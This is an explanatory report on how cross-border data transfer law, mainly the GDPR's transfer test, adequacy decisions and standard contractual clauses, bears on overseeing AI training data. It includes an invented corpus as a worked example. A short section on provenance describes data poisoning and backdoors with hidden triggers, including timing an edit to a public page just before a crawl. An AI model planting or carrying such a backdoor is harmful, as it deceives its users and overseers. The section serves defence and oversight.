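# Cross-border data flow rules and the oversight of AI training data

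## How training data crosses borders, and what overseeing it requires

Cross-border data flow rules are the laws, contracts and trade agreements that govern when and on what terms data may leave one country for another. Governments wrote most of them to protect privacy, guard national security, keep records within reach of their own inspectors or keep trade open. The rules also affect artificial intelligence, because developers train AI models on enormous amounts of text, code, images and other material gathered from many countries. This training data includes any material used to adjust a model after the main training run.

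Regulators and outside researchers may want to inspect AI training data to learn where it came from or whether somebody planted something harmful in it. Both questions matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whose developers train on the largest collections and publish little about them. Data flow rules already govern the movement of much of this material, and some give an authority the power to inspect. How much these rules could help depends on what happens to the data on its way into a model.

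### From web page to model weights

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. In a typical one, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video.

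Web pages supply most of the training text where developers document their data openly. They make up roughly 80% of the tokens in *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a small model built to make every step of training auditable. Developers collect pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they find. OpenAI runs one called GPTBot, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 names ClaudeBot. This collection crosses borders because a crawler in one country fetches pages from servers in many others. Both companies also use Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that held more than 300 billion pages in early 2026, according to *Rethinking AI data*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. OpenAI dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. It gives no explanation, but presumably somebody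 else collected the earliest pages.

Other training data also crosses borders. Developers license archives from publishers and buy datasets from brokers. OpenAI and Anthropic both report using private datasets from third parties, but neither names the sources. Developers also collect chats and coding sessions from users wherever they live, subject to privacy settings, and a company that runs a social network can add posts. They pay people to write examples too, and OpenAI mentions experienced professionals who helped create data representing real office work. The writer, the agency and the developer may be in three different countries. Developers also generate text with other models. OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus some third-party models that it does not identify. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and the outputs cross a border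 whenever the stronger model runs abroad.

Raw web collections contain a lot of junk and repetition, so developers discard most of the documents. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, the researchers began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Filters for spam, adult content, length, repetitive text and language left 38.8 billion. The team then computed a hash of each document, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical texts, and deleted exact copies, which left 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion documents, or 36.5 trillion bytes of text. In *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes another web collection, fingerprinting alone cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

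Training data can be cleaned anywhere, and often someone else has already cleaned it. The OPEN-1B team combined four public sources, applied three simple filters, and otherwise relied on cleaning by the sources' publishers. A developer can therefore inherit decisions that people in another country made years earlier.

The developer next stores the data. Cloud companies may keep copies of a file in several countries, and when a computer sends the file, it splits the file into packets that take whatever route is shortest or least congested. *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), a joint study by the OECD (a policy forum of mostly wealthy countries) and the World Trade Organization, gives the example of a file sent from Brazil to Japan, whose packets may pass through the United States and Europe. Even a transmission that looks domestic can cross a border. The developer then copies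 the cleaned data to the computers that will train the model, which may be on a different continent from where the data is stored.

Training turns the data into model weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up 64 billion bytes, less than a five-hundredth of the web pool. Most of the original wording is lost in training, but models memorise some passages, so the OECD's definition of data can include a model itself. If the company copies the weights to data centres in other countries, the question of what has crossed a border comes up again, this time for a file in which nobody can easily locate one person's information.

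### An invented corpus

Developers do not publish enough for a worked example based on real data, so this one is hypothetical. Suppose a developer has 10 billion documents after cleaning and will train its model on all of them.

| Source | Documents | Share | How a border may come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawled from the web | 8 billion | 80% | A crawler fetches pages from servers in other countries |
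| Licensed or bought | 1 billion | 10% | A publisher or broker delivers its archive to a developer abroad |
| Users | 600 million | 6% | The company moves chats from the user's region to its training site |
| Generated by models | 350 million | 3.5% | A model running abroad returns its outputs |
| Written by contractors | 50 million | 0.5% | People abroad write examples and upload them |

The figures are illustrative. The total is close to the 9.97 billion documents in Olmo 3's full cleaned pool, and the web's share is based on OPEN-1B, which counts tokens rather than documents. The split among the other four sources is invented, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a breakdown.

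The size of a data source is a poor guide to its legal difficulty. The 600 million user documents are a small share of the data, but a great many of them will concern identifiable people. The 8 billion web pages mix different kinds of material. One forum post may contain both somebody's medical history and a pasted newspaper article, and European law treats personal data and copyrighted work under separate regimes. A developer cannot sort 8 billion pages by hand to find out which rules apply to each.

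### Four families of rules

The most common rules set conditions on exports of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Under EU law, a "transfer" occurs when an organisation subject to EU data protection law discloses personal data, or makes it available, to another organisation outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Not every movement of data across a border meets this definition. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, cite a count of 172 countries and autonomous regions with laws that restrict or complicate exports of personal data as of 2024. In their own classification of 158 countries, 71 had rules at least as strict as the EU's by the end of that year.

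A data localisation law requires organisations to store or process certain data inside the country. Some writers also apply the term to restrictions on sending data abroad, such as requiring official approval. Under the narrower definition, 40 countries had a total of 100 measures by early 2023, according to the OECD's *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, and more than two-thirds of these measures combined local storage with a ban on sending the data abroad. The measures tend to target particular sectors, such as banking, telecommunications and government, and only 14% are aimed directly at personal data.

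Under security screening, a government reviews or forbids data exports that it considers dangerous to the state, regardless of what the people in the data think. China requires official approval for exports of what its law calls "important data". The United States restricts sales of bulk sensitive personal data to six countries of concern, including China, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Geopolitical fragmentation, the AI race, and global data flows* describes. Counts of privacy laws miss such rules. Kässi and Lehdonvirta list the United States as having no rules on cross-border flows because they classify general privacy statutes, and the American rule is a national security measure.

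By contrast, some international commitments favour the free flow of data. Trade agreements modelled on the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada limit their signatories' power to restrict data flows or require local storage. South Centre's *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026) criticises these limits. Data Free Flow with Trust, the policy aim that Japan launched in 2019, is a softer commitment.

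One country can belong to several families, for example by having strict rules for health records and none for maintenance logs. The rules also keep changing. The OECD counted 44 countries that introduced or substantially revised their rules on cross-border data between 2014 and 2025.

### Provenance and poisoning

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who handled it, when, and what changes they made. For a single web page in the invented corpus, a full record would give the address, the crawl date, the crawler or archive, the software that extracted the text, and each filter the page passed. Ordinary cleaning damages such records. Olmo 3 reports keeping only the document with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-identical documents. If a Portuguese newspaper's article also appears on a dozen copycat sites, the surviving document may well come from a copycat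 in another country, with nothing in it to show that the text began in Portugal.

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the resulting model misbehaves in a way the planter chose. Often the aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and experimenters have produced backdoors with very few planted documents. An accurate provenance record does not guarantee that a document is safe. If an attacker edits a well-known public page the day before a crawler visits, the record will show the correct address and date even though the text is poisoned. The record can still help a defender decide where to start looking and find everything else that came by the same route.

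### What a check needs

Anyone who wants to check training data, for its origin or for planted material, needs five things.

1. A legal right to look. Somebody must be able to compel access, or hold a contract that grants it. Reading a published summary is no substitute. Some data flow rules do supply this right, since governments often require local storage precisely so that their regulators can audit the data. New Zealand manages it without localisation: firms may keep business records abroad if the records meet set standards of integrity and access.

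2. Coverage of the whole corpus. An inspector who may open only the user documents would miss 94% of the invented corpus. The AI Act summaries do address every source, but thinly. The template deliberately limits detail to protect trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and its top size band for text is simply "more than 10 trillion tokens". AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, had 80 summaries on file by late 2026 and listed 46 more models that appeared to need one and had none that its researchers could find. They graded GPT-6 Astra's summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

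3. Proof that the data on show is the data the model trained on. This is hard even for developers with nothing to hide. The training mixes that the Olmo 3 team released are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled, made afterwards. A hash commitment would help: the developer fingerprints the dataset before training and lodges the fingerprint with someone else, so that any later change to the data becomes detectable. An inspector would still need evidence that the computers read that dataset and no other.

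4. Access early enough to act. OpenAI was still collecting data for GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, dated its summary 2 September, and put the model on the EU market the next day. By that point a developer has already paid for the training run, and the remedies are crude. South Korea's data protection authority ordered the Chinese payments company Alipay to destroy AI models containing personal information that had gone to China unlawfully. Such an order may punish and deter, but it cannot take a bad document out before the model learns from it.

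5. An inspector with the mandate and the skill to judge what is there. A privacy regulator may know exactly what to do about a leaked medical record and have neither the authority nor the training to look for a backdoor. Numbers add to the difficulty. At one document per second, without sleep, a single reader would need more than 300 years to get through the invented corpus, so the inspector must be able to sample it well, search it with software and understand what the cleaning steps have already removed.

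## Which training data counts as exported under European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has separate rules for which organisations it covers and for exports of personal data. Article 3 determines whether the regulation applies to an organisation for a particular use of data, and it can apply to a company with no office in Europe. Chapter V sets extra conditions for a "transfer" of personal data out of the European Economic Area (EEA), for instance that the European Commission has approved the destination country or that the parties have signed approved contract terms. An AI developer in California can therefore owe Europeans most of the duties in the GDPR for a dataset that does not count as exported under Chapter V.

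The GDPR does not define "transfer". The working definition comes from *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023), issued by the European Data Protection Board, the body in which national supervisory authorities agree on how to read the law. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they set out how the authorities that enforce the GDPR interpret it.

### The three-part test

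The test relies on two terms. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. A transfer takes place when all of these are true:

1. The sender, or exporter, is a controller or processor, and the GDPR binds it for the activity in question.
2. The exporter discloses the data to another controller or processor, the importer, or makes it available to them in some other way.
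3. The importer is outside the EEA, whether or not the GDPR binds the importer too.

If a support company in India views records stored on a server in Frankfurt, that is a transfer. Storing records with a cloud provider outside the EEA is also a transfer. A transfer must involve two separate organisations, however. The EDPB gives the example of George, who works for a Polish company and opens its database from his laptop on a business trip abroad. This is not a transfer, because George is part of the company and it has disclosed nothing to anyone else. Companies in the same corporate group can count as separate organisations. For example, an Irish subsidiary that sends staff records to its foreign parent's central database makes a transfer.

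Under this test, a company outside the EEA that is subject to the GDPR makes a transfer when it passes European data to a contractor also outside the EEA, even if both have offices in the same city.

Data that people hand over themselves does not count as exported. In another of the EDPB's examples, Maria, in Rome, types her name and address into the website of a clothing shop that a company abroad runs for European customers. The data leaves Italy, but there is no exporter, because an exporter must be a controller or a processor and Maria is neither when she gives her own details. The GDPR still binds the shop because it targets the EU market.

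Maria is less well protected when she books a room on the website of a New York hotel that does not target Europeans. There is no transfer, and the GDPR does not bind the hotel either. If she books the same room through a European travel agency, the agency's message to the hotel is a transfer. The hotel learns the same facts in both cases, but Chapter V applies only in the second, because a European intermediary sends the data.

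### Publishing a page: the *Lindqvist* case

The leading decision on web pages, the largest source of training text, is more than twenty years old. It concerned Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in the Swedish parish of Alseda who set up web pages in 1998 to help parishioners prepare for confirmation. She described 18 colleagues on them, mentioning that one had injured her foot and was working part-time. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003), she was fined 4,000 kronor (about €450). One of the three grounds was that she had transferred data to other countries without permission.

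The Swedish government and the European Commission told the Court that putting personal data on a web page accessible from abroad was a transfer, even if no one abroad ever viewed it. The Dutch government thought "transfer" meant intentionally sending data abroad, and the British government distinguished sending data to a country from leaving it accessible there.

In *Lindqvist* (2003), the CJEU held that uploading personal data to a web page was not a transfer. Lindqvist's pages were not sent automatically to anyone. Readers had to connect and take steps to fetch them, and the data then came through the hosting provider's computers, not directly from her. The court also noted that the 1995 directive, the GDPR's predecessor, had no provisions on the internet. Its most persuasive reason was that if uploading a page were a transfer, it would be a transfer to every country with internet access.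 As soon as the Commission found one country's protection inadequate, EU governments would have to stop anyone from putting personal data online.

The ruling covers only an individual who loads data onto a page stored with a hosting provider established in the EU. The Court said expressly that it was not ruling on what hosting providers do.

### Does a foreign crawler have an exporter?

Suppose a Californian developer's crawler copies a public forum that a German company runs from Frankfurt. The developer cannot export data to itself, and the users who posted about themselves are not exporters because they disclosed their own data. The GDPR binds the German company, but if *Lindqvist* extends to companies, the company made no transfer by publishing the posts, and the crawler is like a foreign reader who visits the site to fetch them. On this reading, the copying has no exporter, so Chapter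 V of the GDPR does not apply.

There are decent arguments that scraped posts do count as exported. The forum's server transmits the posts to a foreign controller when the crawler requests them, which, taken literally, meets all three parts of the EDPB's test. The EDPB also treats data that leaves through cookies, the small files that websites place in a visitor's browser, as transmitted by the site's operator and not by the visitor, so an operator can be an exporter even when a machine does the sending. Besides, *Lindqvist* rested partly on the state of the internet when legislators wrote the 1995 directive. The legislators who wrote the GDPR two decades later were familiar with the internet but still left "transfer" undefined, which may mean that they accepted the ruling or simply did not address it.

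The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks. The EDPB's examples of making data available include creating an account for someone, accepting a request for remote access and handing over a password. In each case the exporter chooses the recipient, but a website does not choose who reads an open page. Treating every foreign request as an export would also bring back the consequence the Court wanted to avoid, since a forum cannot realistically sign contracts with every reader in Singapore. A court could limit the rule to bulk copying, but that would place the burden on the website, which may not know that the copying is happening.

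Crawling open web pages is probably not a transfer. But if a website gives one AI company a login or a dedicated data feed, it has chosen its recipient, and a court would probably call that a transfer even if anyone could read the same pages for free.

The EDPB could have settled the matter in July 2026, when it adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The draft covers developers who collect web content automatically ("scrape" it), hire a scraper, or reuse a dataset that somebody else scraped. The EDPB asks scrapers to identify their sources and discusses their legal grounds at length, but it does not mention third countries, Chapter V or the territorial reach of the GDPR. This omission does not imply approval of either view.

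Under the draft, a contractor that scrapes on a developer's documented instructions is normally a processor, and one that builds a dataset for its own purposes is a controller. Either way, the contractor and the developer are separate organisations, so if a French firm scrapes the Frankfurt forum and delivers the dataset to California, the delivery meets the 2023 test. If the developer's own crawler had collected the same posts, there would be no exporter. A developer can therefore avoid Chapter V at the point of collection by doing its own crawling, which makes transfer law a poor way to track where web data went.

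### How the GDPR can bind the developer anyway

Article 3 of the GDPR applies to activities rather than whole companies, so the regulation may bind a developer for its chatbot but not for another product. It covers processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU. For a company without one, it covers processing related to offering goods or services to people in the EU or to monitoring their behaviour there.

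A chatbot aimed at European customers plainly qualifies as far as their conversations are concerned. It is less clear whether the training crawl qualifies. A supervisory authority could argue that the crawl is related to the product the developer sells in Europe because the developer crawls the web to build that product. The developer could reply that most people named on the crawled pages have never been its customers, and that it collected some of the pages years before it had any European business. An office in the EU would strengthen the authority's case.

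If the GDPR binds the developer, the developer has several duties even when no transfer occurs. It needs a legal ground for the scraping, usually a "legitimate interest" that it must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. It must limit the personal data it collects, and if it cannot contact people individually, it must at least publish information about the scraping. Supervisory authorities can enforce these duties. The EDPB adds that an organisation handling data abroad must consider the risk of excessive government access there, and may have to conclude that the processing would be unlawful even without a transfer.

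European authorities may struggle to enforce the GDPR against a company with no assets or staff in Europe. A scholarly article, *The Long-Arm of the GDPR and its Inherent Weakness*, connects the EDPB's guidelines to a related problem. The Court recognised in a 2020 case about Facebook that extending a protective law to another country does not guarantee equivalent protection if that country's other laws interfere with it. The EDPB cites the same concern as its reason for applying Chapter V even to importers that the GDPR already binds. A foreign developer that crawls the web itself is exposed to the same foreign laws, but has no exporter to impose safeguards on it.

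### Data that is not personal

The GDPR's export rules apply only to personal data, so they do not cover weather tables or most product manuals. Medical files are clearly covered, but a large amount of text falls between these cases and is difficult to classify.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treat information as personal data if it relates to a person and somebody could identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. For information to count as anonymous, the chance of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant. Removing names is often not enough, because a combination of common details can identify someone. For example, a street may have many people in black suits and many people walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit walking a dog.

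Web text often fails this test because the original usually stays online. The EDPB counts an ordinary web search as a possible means of identification, so deleting usernames from forum posts does little to prevent identification if anyone can find the account by searching for a sentence from a post. A contractual promise not to identify anyone helps only as a supplement to technical measures.

The answer can also differ between holders of the same data. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court considered comments that an EU agency for failing banks had passed to an outside firm in coded form. It accepted that information can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EDPB applies this to a hospital that sends coded patient records to an independent research institute: the records stay personal data for the hospital, while the institute's position depends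 on its own ability to identify the patients. This might seem to allow a European company to strip the names from its users' chats and export them freely. Three things stand in the way:

- If the recipient works on the company's behalf, for example by labelling chats, the company's perspective decides, and the chats remain personal data.
- If the recipient is likely to pass the chats to someone who may be able to identify the users, the data is personal for the recipient and for the sender too.
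- In *EDPS v SRB* the Court held that the agency's own view of the data determined whether it had to tell people about the recipient. That ruling concerned the duty to inform. A court might take the same approach to Chapter V, but the judgment does not settle the point.

AI training datasets usually mix personal and non-personal data. Under the draft, if anonymisation fails for some of the people in a dataset and the holder does not treat the parts separately, the whole dataset counts as containing personal data. Chapter V therefore applies when a newspaper sends its archive abroad without separating the parts, even if most of the articles contain no personal data.

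These details may change. Consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, according to the Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte (2026), the Berlin authority that helped lead the drafting. The law firm SKW Schwarz noted during the consultation that EU legislators were still discussing amendments to the GDPR, some of which had concerned the definition of personal data.

### Can model weights be personal data?

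The GDPR does not restrict the export of a model's weights if they contain no personal data, whatever data the model was trained on. Ireland's supervisory authority asked the EDPB in September 2024 whether weights can contain personal data, and the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered that December.

According to the EDPB, a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that a user could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Supervisory authorities must decide case by case. In a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EDPB reasoned that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the model was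 not designed to reveal it.

Hamburg's data protection authority had concluded a few months earlier that large language models do not store personal data. *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts this position with the EDPB's, counts 161 uses of "may" or "might" in the EDPB's opinion, and predicts that national authorities will diverge. The Hamburg view would be easier to apply, but it is hard to see why a home address that a model has memorised and repeats on request should stop being personal data because it is stored as numbers.

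The opinion's summary does not discuss exports of weights, but the three-part test can easily be applied to them. If a Finnish developer's model fails the anonymity test, copying its weights to servers rented from a cloud company in Texas is a transfer. Copying them to a Texas data centre that the developer owns and runs itself is not a transfer, for the same reason that George's laptop did not count. It is less clear whether publishing the weights for anyone to download is a transfer. The reasoning in *Lindqvist* suggests that it is not, because there is no chosen recipient, but that case concerned a parish web page.

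A developer that claims its model is anonymous must document the claim, and a supervisory authority may examine what the developer did to limit personal data in training, make people harder to identify and resist extraction. A dispute over whether the weights are anonymous can therefore help oversight by giving a regulator a reason to examine how the developer built the training set.

### The invented corpus, source by source

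Suppose the developer of the 10-billion-document corpus is a Californian company that sells its chatbot in Europe and runs its own crawler. The table shows the result of the test for each source when its documents arrive in California.

| Source | Documents | Possible exporter | Transfer on arrival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawled from the web | 8 billion | Probably none | Probably not |
| Licensed or bought | 1 billion | A European publisher or broker | Yes, if the GDPR binds the supplier and the archive contains personal data |
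| Users | 600 million | A European subsidiary that runs the service | Yes through the subsidiary; no if the Californian company collects the chats itself |
| Generated by models | 350 million | A European company that runs the model | Rarely, since few outputs concern real people |
| Written by contractors | 50 million | A European staffing agency | Only if the agency sends personal data |

If crawled pages don't count as exported, the remaining sources come to 2 billion documents, or 20% of the corpus. The amount actually exported would be much lower. An American publisher's archive of American news normally has no exporter bound by the GDPR, and neither do chats that users in Brazil type directly into the Californian company's service. Contractors who upload examples about their own lives are, like Maria, handing over their own data, so those uploads aren't exports either.

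Suppose that European suppliers provide a quarter of the licensed documents, a third of the user documents come through an Irish subsidiary, European agencies send a tenth of the contractors' work, and none of the model outputs qualify. The exported documents would then number 250 million, 200 million and 5 million, a total of 455 million, or about 4.6% of the corpus. Chapter V applies to them only if they contain personal data, though a supplier that sends an unsorted archive has to treat the whole archive as if it did. These proportions are invented, but nearly any plausible set would give a small share, because the web is much larger than the other sources.

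The 20% ceiling applies only to documents entering the company. If Article 3 covers the developer's crawl and the developer then stores the corpus with a separate cloud company outside the EEA, the developer itself becomes an exporter. All the personal data in the 8 billion web pages would then fall under Chapter V, though none of it did when the crawler collected it.

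## Adequacy decisions and transfer contracts: what they permit and what inspection comes with them

Once training data counts as exported, the exporter needs a legal ground for the transfer under Chapter V of the GDPR. In the invented corpus, this applies to about 455 million documents: archives from European suppliers, chats that reach California through an Irish subsidiary, and some contractors' work. Article 45 allows personal data to go to any country that the European Commission has approved in an "adequacy decision". For other destinations, Article 46 requires the exporter to provide its own safeguards, usually in a contract with the recipient. Unlike an adequacy decision, these contracts create new rights to inspect the data, but the strongest of those rights does not apply to a company that receives data to train its own model.

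### How the Commission approves a country

According to Rijo's *Explaining data adequacy* (2026), the Commission can approve a whole country, a territory, one sector within a country or an international organisation. The level of protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, so a country may have different laws if they achieve much the same result. The Commission proposes the decision, the EDPB gives an opinion, representatives of the EU countries vote on the proposal, and the Commission then adopts the decision.

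Article 45 tells the Commission to consider:

- the country's laws and how it applies them, including human rights, national security, government access to personal data and people's ability to obtain a remedy;
- whether an independent authority enforces the data protection rules and has adequate powers;
- the country's international commitments on data protection.

In an adequacy decision, the European Commission approves a country rather than individual datasets. Suppose a Polish publisher sells ten million articles to an AI company in Osaka. The Commission approved Japan in 2019, so the publisher needs no permit or special contract for the transfer. The Commission's *Adequacy decisions* equates transfers of this kind with transmissions inside the EU. The publisher still needs a lawful reason to disclose personal data, as it would if the buyer were in Lisbon, but no official inspects the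 articles.

The GDPR requires the Commission to review its adequacy decisions at least every four years, and it looks at the same things again. It published its first review of South Korea in July 2026. The EDPB's statement on that review deals mainly with changes in Korean law, according to *Actualité du CEPD*, published by CNIL, the French authority. Such a review can show that a regulator has lost its powers, but it is very unlikely to detect that a company in Seoul trained a model on French medical records.

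### Which countries the decisions cover

As of December 2026, the Commission's adequacy decisions cover 16 countries and territories: Andorra, Argentina, Brazil, Canada, the Faroe Islands, Guernsey, Israel, the Isle of Man, Japan, Jersey, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uruguay. The Canadian decision applies only to commercial organisations, and the American one only to companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The Commission also approved the European Patent Organisation in July 2025.

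Brazil is the newest country on the list. The Commission adopted its decision on 26 January 2026, and Brazil approved the EU in return (Kanstinger, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*, 2026). The EU and Kenya announced progress towards a similar arrangement in November but had not adopted one. The Commission renewed its approval of the UK in December 2025, and the renewed decisions expire on 27 December 2031 unless it extends them (Lewis Silkin, *EU Santa delivers expected, but still welcome, gift of adequacy this Christmas*, 2025).

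The adequacy list leaves out most of the world's population. Before Brazil's approval, the law firm Freshfields calculated in *Rising risks and shifting rules for international data transfers* that 9.2% of people outside the EEA lived in a country with full or partial adequacy. Adding Brazil raises that to about 12%. China and India are not on the list, so a European company that hires a firm in either country to label training examples needs a contract under Article 46 if the examples contain personal data.

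### Three arrangements with the United States

The Commission has approved transfers to the United States three times, and the Court of Justice has annulled two of those decisions. Under the first arrangement, Safe Harbor (2000), American companies certified that they followed a set of privacy principles. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American electronic surveillance in 2013, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish authority about Facebook's transfers. The Court annulled the Safe Harbor decision in *Schrems I* (2015). The companies' certifications did not bind the US government, and Safe Harbor did not limit American surveillance powers.

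The Privacy Shield (2016) added stricter rules for companies and an ombudsperson for complaints about surveillance. In *Schrems II* (2020) the Court annulled this decision too, because the ombudsperson was not independent and could not bind the intelligence agencies, and because American law still allowed disproportionate access to European data.

The Data Privacy Framework, which the Commission approved in July 2023, is meant to answer both objections. President Biden's Executive Order 14086 limits signals intelligence to what is necessary and proportionate, and an accompanying regulation created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The court sits within the executive branch, but its decisions bind the agencies. The commercial part works much as before. Companies certify to the Department of Commerce that they follow the principles, and the Federal Trade Commission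 (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that break them.

Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports that more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the framework in November 2026. Alex Greenstein, who runs the scheme at the Department of Commerce, explains in the article that a complaint goes first to the company, then to an independent complaints body, and then to binding arbitration. It reaches the FTC only if the company has failed to deal with it at these earlier stages. This may work for someone whose employer has mishandled a file, but it is poorly suited to checking training data because it depends on a person noticing a problem. Somebody whose old chat is one of 600 million in a training set has no easy way to do that.

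### *Latombe* and *Slaughter*

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 decision. He had three main arguments, which Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, goes through in turn:

- The Data Protection Review Court was not independent, because the attorney general appoints its judges after consulting a privacy oversight board that itself belongs to the executive. The General Court replied that the board must be bipartisan and that the rules on the judges' qualifications and oversight made the Review Court independent enough.
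- American agencies collected data in bulk without a judge's prior approval. The General Court held that *Schrems II* requires judicial review but not approval in advance, so review afterwards was sufficient.
- American law had no general ban on important decisions made solely by computers. The General Court found that the GDPR or American laws on credit, housing and employment covered most such decisions.

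The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. Latombe appealed on 31 October, and the appeal was still pending in November 2026. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* stresses that the General Court considered only the facts as they stood in July 2023. The ruling therefore does not account for the many changes since then. For example, in early 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the privacy oversight board, which left it without the quorum it needs to open new investigations.

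A larger change came on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. The European Commission's 2023 decision describes the FTC as independent and states that the president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The EDPB's chair pointed this out in a letter of 31 July (Talus, 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*) and asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affects the framework. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, wants the Commission to withdraw the decision. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), the group counts 259 places where the decision relies on the FTC.

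Officials on both sides disagree with the critics. Greenstein said in November that he saw no practical impact, because the FTC still could, and had to, enforce companies' promises. Louisa Klingvall, who heads the relevant unit at the European Commission, described an "ongoing assessment" but largely shared Greenstein's confidence. She said the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data.

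Klingvall is probably right about the reach of the ruling. Max Noll thinks the framework is in serious trouble, but he accepts in *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that *Slaughter* does not address independence that the executive grants by binding itself, which is how the Data Protection Review Court works. IAPP's *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism* (2026) also argues that the court survives the ruling. The court is vulnerable instead because a president can revoke the executive order behind it.

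Greenstein's argument is less convincing. Article 45 requires the Commission to consider the foreign authority's independence as well as its powers, and an official with full powers may still hesitate to pursue a company that the president favours. Noll cites a 2010 judgment in which the Court of Justice required Germany's data protection authorities to be independent of government even when they supervised only private companies. The best reply is that under the GDPR the Commission must take independence "into account", which could make it one factor among several. Noll thinks it must be a precondition, since the EU treaties require independent supervision. In its letter, the EDPB calls it "one of the key elements", which is a little weaker than a precondition.

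An American president could repair some of the damage by ordering that the FTC's work on European data be independent, as Noll suggests, but that seems unlikely under the present administration. The Commission could also suspend its own decision, but Wilson Sonsini's *SCOTUS Ruling Calls into Question EU-U.S. Personal Data Flows* (2026) considers this unlikely given current politics. So the matter will probably go back to the Court of Justice. Latombe's appeal is poorly suited to raising *Slaughter*, since it concerns a judgment about the facts in 2023. Schrems's lawyers were drafting a new challenge in August 2026 but had not filed it by mid-November.

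### Standard contractual clauses

Where no adequacy decision applies, most exporters use standard contractual clauses, a contract whose terms the Commission has approved in advance. The parties may add only terms that do not contradict the approved ones. The people whose data is sent can enforce many of the terms directly against either party.

In *Schrems II*, the Court upheld an earlier version of the clauses on the condition that the exporter check whether the importer could keep its promises under the law of the destination country. The check is needed because a contract between two companies does not bind a government. In this check, called a transfer impact assessment, the exporter describes the data and the recipient, works out which laws would let the authorities there demand the data, considers how those laws operate in practice, and decides whether extra measures such as encryption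 would solve any problem. If no measure would, the transfer may not go ahead. The supervisory authority can ask to see the written assessment.

Freshfields reports that a Commission expert group called the assessment "burdensome, costly and time-consuming". It produces a document about foreign law. The annex to the clauses is more useful to an inspector of training data, because the parties must use it to list the categories of people and data, the purpose of the transfer and how long the importer will keep the data. For a licensed archive, the annex provides a dated record that a particular supplier sent a particular kind of material to a particular company, but it does not identify individual documents.

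### Who may audit the importer

The clauses come in four versions, called modules, depending on whether each party is a controller or a processor. In the module for a controller that hires a foreign processor, the importer must "allow for and contribute to audits of the processing activities". The exporter may conduct the audit itself or appoint an independent auditor, and the audit may include a visit to the importer's premises. Under three of the modules, a European supervisory authority can also audit the importer, which agrees to "respond to enquiries, submit to audits" and comply with the authority's measures.

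| Sender and recipient | Example with training data | Exporter may audit? | Importer submits to a European authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller to controller | A French publisher sells its archive to a developer that trains its own model | No | Yes |
| Controller to processor | A German developer hires an Indian firm to label chats | Yes | Yes |
| Processor to processor | That firm's European equivalent passes the work to a subcontractor in Manila | Yes | Yes |
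| Processor to controller | A French scraping firm, working for a Californian developer, delivers the dataset | No; the importer may audit the exporter | No |

A frontier developer that trains on data it has bought is normally a controller, since it decides what to do with the data. The French publisher therefore has no standard right to inspect the developer's data centre and see what happened to its archive. The developer only has to keep documentation and show it to the supervisory authority on request. The rules allow the parties to add an audit right to the contract, but the publisher would need enough bargaining power to get one.

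The subsidiary in Ireland might have an audit right if it were the controller and its American parent only trained a model on its instructions, but an audit of its own parent would not be independent. If the parent then used the chats for its own next model, it would be acting as a controller and breaking the terms it had signed.

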